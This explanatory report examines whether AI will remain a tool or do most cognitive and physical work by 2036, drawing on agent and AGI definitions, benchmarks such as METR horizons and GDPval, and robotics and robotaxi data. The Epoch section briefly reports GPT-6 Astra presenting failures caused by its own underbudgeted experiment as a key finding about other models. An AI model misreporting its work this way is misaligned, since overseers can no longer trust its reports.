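# Will AI remain a productivity tool or do most cognitive and physical work within ten years?

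## What is the difference between AI as a tool and AI that does most of the work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising what is in a picture. For most of the field's history, each system did one thing, such as playing chess or sorting mail. The present debate is about what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. People who follow these systems closely mostly agree that they are improving fast, but disagree about what the systems will be doing in the mid-2030s. Some expect them to be powerful tools that people use. Others expect machines to do most of the work people are now paid for, first at desks and later in warehouses, kitchens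 and hospitals.

The predictions that AI will remain a tool and that it will do most of the work partly answer different questions. The first is about who is in charge of the work, and the second is about how much of it machines do.

### Tools and agents

A tool, however capable, does tasks that people choose, direct and answer for. A spreadsheet and a system that drafts an entire contract are both tools, as long as a person picks the task, checks the result and is responsible for any mistakes. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, using software or machines, with little human direction. For example, a person might ask an agent to find out why the March invoices don't add up, and it would open the files, write to the supplier and correct the ledger on its own.

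"Agent" has no settled meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that emphasizes a model directing its own process and use of software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds planning, uncertain outcomes along the way and "little to no human oversight". Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree and rate systems on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to stay consistent over time. That seems right, since there is plenty of middle ground between a tool and an autonomous agent. *From Prompts to Context* (2026), for instance, places a "partner" there, a system that helps shape the work while a person still guides it.

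*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so AI does not stop being a tool just because it becomes more capable. A developer can make a very capable system stop for approval at regular intervals, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats full autonomy as a poor goal in general, because the person or organisation that the system acts for loses control of it. But every stop takes somebody's time, and a system that waits for approval can do only as much work as its supervisor can review. Keeping AI a tool may therefore limit how much work it does, especially as systems get faster.

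### Tasks, jobs and what happens to them

A task is a single piece of work, such as updating a patient's chart. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Cognitive tasks produce information or a decision, and a person could in principle do them at a computer. Physical tasks need a body or a machine to move, handle or repair things, or to care for people in person. Most jobs include both kinds. A nurse, for example, writes charts and checks doses, and also turns patients over in bed.

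AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, such as writing a nurse's charts. If the nurse still writes the charts and AI suggests the wording, that is augmentation. Which label applies depends on whether one looks at the task or the worker, because automating the charts also augments the nurse, who now has more time for patients. The claim that AI "augments workers rather than replacing them" can therefore be true of every nurse on a ward even if the hospital hires fewer nurses next year because it needs fewer hours of charting.

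Even experts give inconsistent forecasts about tasks and jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The median answers were 69 years apart. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the gap must come from how respondents interpreted the two phrases.

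Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Adoption is how many people and firms use it, and for how much of their work. Good test results do not guarantee good work in a particular office. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose an elaborate set of cognitive tests for AI, but warn that such tests do not replace trying a system on the real workflow from end to end.

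Economists often describe AI as a general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into use in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity, the standard example, reorganised factories and homes but remained a tool. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore implies that it is important, but not whether it will remain a tool or do most of the work.

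### Why "AGI" does not settle the question

Much of the public argument focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Whether AI would do most of the work once AGI arrives depends on whose definition of AGI is used.

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used in practically any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition is about work, as is the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition comes closest to the question at hand, but it doesn't specify how to count "most". It compares performance, so a system could qualify before any employer had bought it. It also requires autonomy, so an equally able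 system working under close human direction would arguably not qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists give to people, weights ten abilities equally, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The test excludes motor skills, touch, and specialised, economically valuable know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation. A system that scored 100% might handle a great deal of desk work but be unable to do physical work such as bricklaying.

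*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a bar that is lower in one respect. It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and it leaves aside forecasts about robots. But employers rarely pay for median ability. The median person cannot prepare a company's tax return or read an X-ray, and people can earn a living from such work because most others can't do it. An AI that only met this definition could therefore do less paid work than the definition seems to suggest. Genewein and colleagues do expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are.

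That unevenness also complicates finer distinctions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also achieve feats such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. Legg's scale puts the ordinary tasks first. Yet Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which is far beyond most people, among AI's achievements so far, while still describing AGI as a future development.

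Better evidence will not settle the disagreement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that generative AI already amounts to AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper assessed this claim under several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It could not be decided under the economic definitions, because evidence that AI was substituting for labour was lacking. This was one author's own scoring, and other judges might mark some definitions differently, but the economic result still indicates that no test of a system in isolation can show that it has taken over work.

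Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for what most people fear or hope for. It means AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. Affordability matters because few firms would replace a bookkeeper with a system that costs $200 an hour to run, even if it outdid every bookkeeper and might count towards OpenAI's definition of AGI. Conversely, a few hundred narrow systems, such as one for invoices, one for driving lorries and one for reading scans, could together do most paid work without any of them being an AGI.

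### How to count "most work"

In a hypothetical office, the staff work a combined 100 hours a week on 20 recurring tasks. AI takes over the 14 routine tasks, which used to fill 60 of those hours at $30 an hour. The other six, such as negotiating with clients, fill 40 hours at $60 an hour. Nobody loses a job, and the staff spend the 60 freed hours visiting customers they never had time for and designing a new service.

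| What one counts | AI's share | Is it "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the old list (14 of 20) | 70% | Yes |
| Hours the old work took (60 of 100) | 60% | Yes |
| Wages paid for the old work ($1,800 of $4,200) | 43% | No |
| All the work the office now does (60 of 160 hours' worth) | 37.5% | No |

AI does 60% of the office's old work, and the staff still work 100 hours. The predictions that AI would do most of the office's work and that the staff would be as busy as ever were both right.

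The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. It values AI's output at the hours people would have needed to produce it, and output tends to grow as it gets cheaper. If the AI produces three times as many reports as the staff once did, it is doing 180 hours' worth of work out of 280, or 64%, and again nobody's week has got shorter. By this measure, computers have done most of the world's arithmetic for decades. Wages can measure AI's share only if the work is valued at pay rates from before the change, because AI earns no wage and any wages still paid will always go to people.

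The choice of measure also matters for whole countries. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of US wages. Jobs that can be done fully remotely are a fair stand-in for purely cognitive ones. If AI took over all of them and nothing else, it would do a little over a third of US work measured by jobs, and almost half measured by wages. To do most of the work, AI would also have to take over desk work in other jobs, such as a nurse's charting, or machines would have to take on physical work.

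### The farming precedent

Something like the office example has already happened across a whole country. In 1900 about 41% of American workers worked in agriculture, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The share fell to 16% by 1945, 4% by 1970 and about 2% by 2000. Tractors and combine harvesters took over the ploughing, reaping and hauling, better seed and fertiliser raised the yield of each acre, and the country produced far more food than before. Machines came to do most of the farm work without causing mass idleness. Total US employment grew from under 30 million in 1900 to well over 130 million by the end of the century, mostly in work unrelated to farming.

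The tractor also remained a tool, because a farmer still chose the field, drove the machine and bore the loss if the crop failed. AI can therefore remain a tool and also do most of the work, at least if "work" means the tasks people do today.

The farming precedent may only partly apply to AI. The move out of farming took most of a century, and much of it happened as farmers' children took up other trades, which is easier than retraining a fifty-year-old bookkeeper. A more serious difference is that people who left farms went on to teach, type and sell, which tractors can't do, while a system that met OpenAI's definition might learn new tasks about as fast as people invented them. In the office example, the outcome depended on the staff having other work to do. If there had been no new tasks, or if AI had taken those too, the staff would be working 40 hours between them and the weekly payroll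 would have dropped from $4,200 to $2,400, with AI doing the same 60% of the old work.

### Two questions about 2036

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in everyday products and workflows, and when society measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI soon and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until many years later may both be right. The gaps between these stages have sometimes been long, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the technology is.

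Whether AI will remain a tool or do most of the work is better treated as two questions. The first is whether AI, together with the machines it controls, will be able by 2036 to do most of the work that people are paid for today, and the second is whether it will actually be doing that work. Tests, trends and robot trials help answer the first, while the second needs evidence from payrolls, working hours and what firms hand over to AI. The second depends on the first, but AI could be able to do most work in 2036 and still be doing rather little of it. For both questions, the fairest measure is probably the hours that today's work takes. A list of tasks gives a five-minute chore the same weight as a week's project, and a count of wages gives an hour of a lawyer's time several times the weight of a carer's. Cognitive and physical work need separate answers, since a system that can do nearly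 all desk work may still be unable to do physical tasks such as changing a bed.

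## How much cognitive work can AI do on its own today?

AI can now finish many well-specified desk tasks without help, including some programming jobs that would take a skilled person a week. It does much worse on whole projects that must be good enough for a client or manager to accept without changes. Success rates on the tests closest to paid work range from under 3% to about 70%, largely because the tasks and standards differ, so a single figure for AI's share of cognitive work would not be very informative.

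### Tasks measured by the time they take people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

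P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

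The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Its successor, released ten weeks later, reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Cotra (2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours. By then METR was running out of long enough tasks, since only 5 of its 228 take people that long (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

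METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

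The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are most likely on long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

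A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The time horizon's main weakness as a guide to paid work is the kind of task it is based on. METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software could score. METR also compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in their first week. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the 2025 data, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google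 have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted scores from another index into hours, but METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of leaving it to an automatic check.

### Would anyone accept the work?

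The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in 23 fields including architecture and animation. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent in 2025 passed on 2.5% of the projects. The most common faults were work below a professional standard and incomplete or malformed deliverables.

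That score is over a year old and almost certainly understates what current systems can do. The index also gives no partial credit, so an animation with one bad scene counts the same as a blank file. It therefore measures full automation well but is a poor guide to how much labour AI could save.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives a far more favourable picture. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals supply the tasks and their own finished work, and other professionals compare that work with the AI's without knowing which is which. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI won more than half of these comparisons in some occupations. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons overall.

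Somerstep and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests partly to each using its own custom-made tasks. The tests also apply different standards. A GDPval judge picks the better of two documents, which may still contain a mistake that would matter to a client. GDPval tasks also come with the relevant files attached, whereas an office analyst may spend half the day finding the right spreadsheet.

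Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of fields. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few valuable areas. Their own 206-task test includes chip design, law and finance but leaves out government and real estate. That selection may well be better for ranking the newest models, but GDPval's broad range of fields is an advantage when the question is about most work.

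Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could replace its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

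A person would still have had to reject or revise every one of those outputs, so the result does not mean AI could do 65% of the work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with too small a budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch did drop one task from the test, making basic charts, because AI could now usually do it in one try, and staff have partly handed that job over to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up in November, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one small research group are a narrow sample, but few other tests use a real employer's own standard.

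### Crashing waves or rising tides

Each of these tests uses at most a few thousand tasks, and most lean towards technical work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) set out to cover nearly the whole range of US occupations. They wanted to know how good AI is at ordinary tasks and how it improves. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it gets gradually better at almost everything at once, and workers can see the change coming.

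The study started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,786 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 selected 11,768 where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of them. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

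Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than the average worker's. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on both short and long tasks. If that trend continued, the success rate on hour-and-a-half tasks would be near 80% by now.

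The evidence favours the rising tide. On the workers' ratings, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the chance of success by only about 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data in the same way, success fell four times as steeply with task length. If the chance of success started at 50%, a tenfold longer task would lower it to about 43% on the workers' ratings and about 25% on METR's tasks. Newer models improved on older ones about equally at every task length, while larger models outperformed smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks.

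In the study, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend. This figure is easy to misread because the curve is so flat that a doubling in task length corresponds to only about two percentage points of success. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

They concluded that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in the workers' time estimates could explain most of the difference in slope. They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, such as finding a particular bug, while the O\*NET tasks include many letters, plans and recommendations that can be good in several ways.

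The test's format may also have flattened the curve. Every example came with all the information needed, and the models replied once, in no more than 700 words, without opening files or using software. The average task took people more than ten hours. A reply that short seems unlikely to replace that much work very often, so a high rating may sometimes reflect a good answer about the task rather than the ability to do it.

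If progress continued at the same rate, AI would produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The projection covers only tasks with a substantial text component.

### Why a small error rate matters

Few employers would keep a clerk who got three letters in ten wrong, so it matters how reliably AI can do a task. When Mertens and colleagues raised the required success rate from 60% to 80%, the longest task the best models could manage shrank from at least an hour and a half to about five minutes or less.

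Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps, AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing the 100-step job from 37% to 90%. A better model could achieve that, and so could a check that catches nine in ten errors in time to fix them. This helps explain how time horizons can grow so quickly, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete with the same chance of success. It also explains why programming agents benefit from running their code and correcting what fails.

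AI's success rate falls more slowly with task length in real work than in the table. If AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and a task ten times as long gave it ten times as many chances to fail, it would succeed at the longer task only 0.6% of the time. Judging by the workers' ratings, it would succeed about 53% of the time. Many mistakes in desk work are harmless or easy to fix, and a report that takes all day doesn't necessarily have more steps where a mistake would ruin it than one that takes an hour.

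AI still gets details wrong. Somerstep and colleagues tested an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 simulated office scenarios. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right overall procedure, but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. The same model wrote the scenarios and simulated the software, so the numbers are rough. Even so, this pattern is a problem for supervisors, because work with the right outline and a few wrong entries takes longer to check than obviously bad work.

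A single good result is also weak evidence that AI will do the same thing again. If a system reads an invoice correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it reads five in a row correctly is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The chance of at least one mistake rises from 3% for one invoice to 14% for five. If the mistakes instead cluster on certain kinds of invoice, as GPT-5's failures clustered on certain tasks in METR's tests, runs without a mistake are more common, and a supervisor can learn which invoices to check.

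### Checkable and open-ended work

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In programming, a test suite can score thousands of attempts in minutes. In mathematics, software can check a final answer against a known one or verify a proof. No comparable test exists for business strategies. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

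In one exercise in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch's staff likewise found AI better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

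Tasks that software can score are easy to train AI on and to turn into benchmarks, so published scores come disproportionately from the kind of work AI does best. That is a good reason to give extra weight to tests in which people judge the result, even though these tests are smaller and slower to update.

Open-ended work has not stood still, however. Most of the tasks that Mertens and colleagues used have no single right answer, and AI got better at them every year. The ratings by field don't divide neatly between technical work and the rest either:

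| Field | Answers usable without edits | Drop for a task ten times as long* |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 3 points |
| Teaching and libraries | 61% | 4 points |
| Management | 56% | 7 points |
| Business and finance | 56% | 4 points |
| Computing and mathematics | 56% | 7 points |
| Law | 50% | no clear effect |

\*Starting from a success rate of 60%.

Computing scored no higher than management, probably because the models in this study could not run their code and fix it. Much of AI's advantage in programming may therefore come from testing its code as it works. Law had the lowest score of any field, though that score is based on only 600 ratings.

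In law, management and teaching, the first tasks AI takes over are likely to be those whose results can be checked. Software can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists and that the quotation from it is accurate. It can't check a decision to settle in the same way, because the result may take a year to emerge and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. A manager can have AI reconcile a budget or draft a schedule, but can't test a reorganisation a thousand times before choosing one. AI can mark algebra reliably, but working out why a child has stopped trying depends on things that nobody has written down. Where no automatic check exists, developers can train AI on experts' ratings, but these are slow and expensive to collect, and training on them favours legal advice or lesson plans that look good to the rater, even if the advice or plan is wrong.

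## How much physical work can machines do, and how fast could that grow?

Machines do a great deal of physical work in places built around them, such as car factories, but very little in homes, in hospitals or on building sites, where objects move and the job changes from day to day. Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI doing paid physical work among the public, and the largest fleets have only a few thousand cars. Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast from a tiny base, but even if output doubled every year until 2036, there would be only about one humanoid for every 30 workers in the world.

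### Why movement is harder than mathematics

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been refining sight, balance and grasping in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so well that people use these abilities without effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it, though it may need little computation.

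Physical skill may also be hard for machines because they have few records of it to learn from. People write down their reasoning, so language models can learn accountancy or algebra from text. Hardly anyone writes down how to get a sleeping patient's arm into a sleeve, and a written account wouldn't help much anyway. If this lack of records is most of the problem, companies can overcome it by paying to record a lot of movement, but if evolution is the whole explanation, physical skill will probably stay hard for a long time.

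Robots have improved faster at moving around than at handling objects. Developers train them to walk in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can fall over without damage, and humanoids can now run, dance and do backflips. This method has helped less with handling objects because simulators model cloth, cables and wet lettuce much less accurately than a foot on a hard floor. A video of a backflip is therefore poor evidence that the robot could unpack a bag of shopping.

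### From camera images to movements

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that takes in pictures and produces movements. Several times a second, the model receives the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the current angles of the robot's joints. It then produces a short run of movements:

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = π(images, instruction, joint angles)

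Here π is the model, and each a is a set of target positions for the joints and gripper, with successive sets a fraction of a second apart. Simpler, faster software drives the motors towards those targets. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new pictures and starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided each direction of movement into 256 steps and wrote the steps as text, so a language model could predict them. π0 (2024), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, instead starts with random movements and refines them into a smooth sequence of 50. Both learned mainly by imitation, predicting what a person steering a robot by remote control would do next.

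Starting from a language model gives a robot general knowledge that its robot training didn't include. RT-2 could move a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, though she appeared in none of its robot training. But pictures and text from the web mostly help a robot recognise a can, and are much less useful for learning how firmly to hold it. Learning by imitation also lets small errors build up. If the gripper drifts a centimetre, the robot may end up in a position that no operator demonstrated, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

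### Data, touch and the cost of mistakes

Robot models are trained on far less material than language models, measured by the time a person would need to go through it. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Physical Intelligence trained its robot model π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, a little over one year. Another start-up, Generalist, reported 270,000 hours in late 2025, or about 31 years. The comparison is loose because an hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading.

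Remote-controlled demonstrations are expensive because each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but they don't record how hard anyone pressed or pulled. Robots already in use could be a much larger source of data. If 50,000 of them each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 100 million hours annually. Much of that data would be repetitive, and customers will only keep robots running that long if the robots are already useful. Once they are, though, the data shortage could ease quickly.

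Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, doubts that more video will be enough to teach robots dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, even though they could still see. Speech and image recognition improved once there was enough data, but engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures. Brooks argues that there is no comparable tradition of recording touch.

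This objection is strong for tasks such as threading a cable behind a panel, but weaker for others. Surgeons have operated for years through robotic arms that gave them little or no sense of touch, and people controlling simple two-fingered grippers can fold laundry by sight. Touch seems to matter most for speed and for tasks where the hand blocks the view.

A slow robot can still be worth buying if nobody has to watch it. Suppose a humanoid costs $20,000 a year, including repairs, and runs for 5,000 hours at half a person's speed. It does as much work as a person does in 2,500 hours, at $8 for each of those hours. If one supervisor on $25 an hour watches five robots, supervision adds another $10, more than the robot costs. If one supervisor watches 50 robots, it adds only $1. The amount of supervision affects the price of the work more than moderate changes in the cost of the machine.

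Reliability is also harder to achieve in physical work than in programming, where an agent can run its code, see what fails and try again. A robot that breaks a plate can't undo the damage, and someone has to clean up. Mistakes can also injure people. A walking humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so cutting the power in an emergency may cause a 60-kilogram robot to fall on someone nearby. Brooks recommends keeping at least three metres away from a full-sized one.

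### What machines do on site

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 200,000 must have gone out of service. Most industrial robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts along paths that engineers have set in advance, often behind a fence. They are fast and very reliable because each part arrives in the same place every time.

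Outside factories, suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Almost half were for transport and logistics, such as carts that carry goods around a warehouse. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so they probably understate the market. They also don't show how many of the robots work without a person controlling them. A surgical robot, for example, is a tool, since the surgeon guides every cut.

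#### Driverless taxis

Alphabet's Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) reports that in China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, WeRide had a fleet of more than 1,800 at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go operated in 30 cities by October. Pony.ai now covers the running costs of each car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but it still loses money overall.

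Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, a record, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars are largely unsupervised, but remote staff helped them about 162,000 times in the third quarter, or four times per 100 rides. That is once every 206 miles, a rate that had not improved since the previous quarter. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

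Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. By the company's own comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. They also had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. The data come from crash reports that US regulators require, and outsiders can check which reports Waymo counted.

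An effect that large is hard to dismiss, but the human figures exclude freeways and include drunk and newly qualified drivers. Sober professionals would be a tougher comparison. It is also too early to say much about deaths alone, because at the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only three or four over that distance.

Waymo's recent trouble has come from unusual situations. In November it recalled its entire fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers reports. California had barred the cars from freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The US road safety regulator was also investigating how 2,895 of the cars behaved around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over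 School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Unlike human taxi drivers, Waymo's cars share software, so one flaw can take thousands of them off the freeway at once, and a fix can reach every car within days.

Waymo reportedly wants to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To meet the first target, it would have had to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of 2026.

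#### Humanoid robots

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000 to more than 40,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports estimates of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 by Counterpoint Research, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites IDC's count of nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a report from another Chinese industry body that put China's shipments above 40,000. The counts presumably use different definitions of a humanoid. All are far above the roughly 7,000 full-sized humanoids that the International Federation of Robotics recorded for all of 2025, but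 that figure excludes smaller models and those meant for research or entertainment.

Sources also disagree about what the robots do. According to the industry report that Tao and Zhang cover, humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same conference, refers to "trial factory lines", and its photograph shows humanoids sorting smartphones at a company's stand. The International Federation of Robotics finds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely, and it sees no strong business case yet, particularly in industry. The federation's account is more believable because it represents robot makers and has little reason to play down their products.

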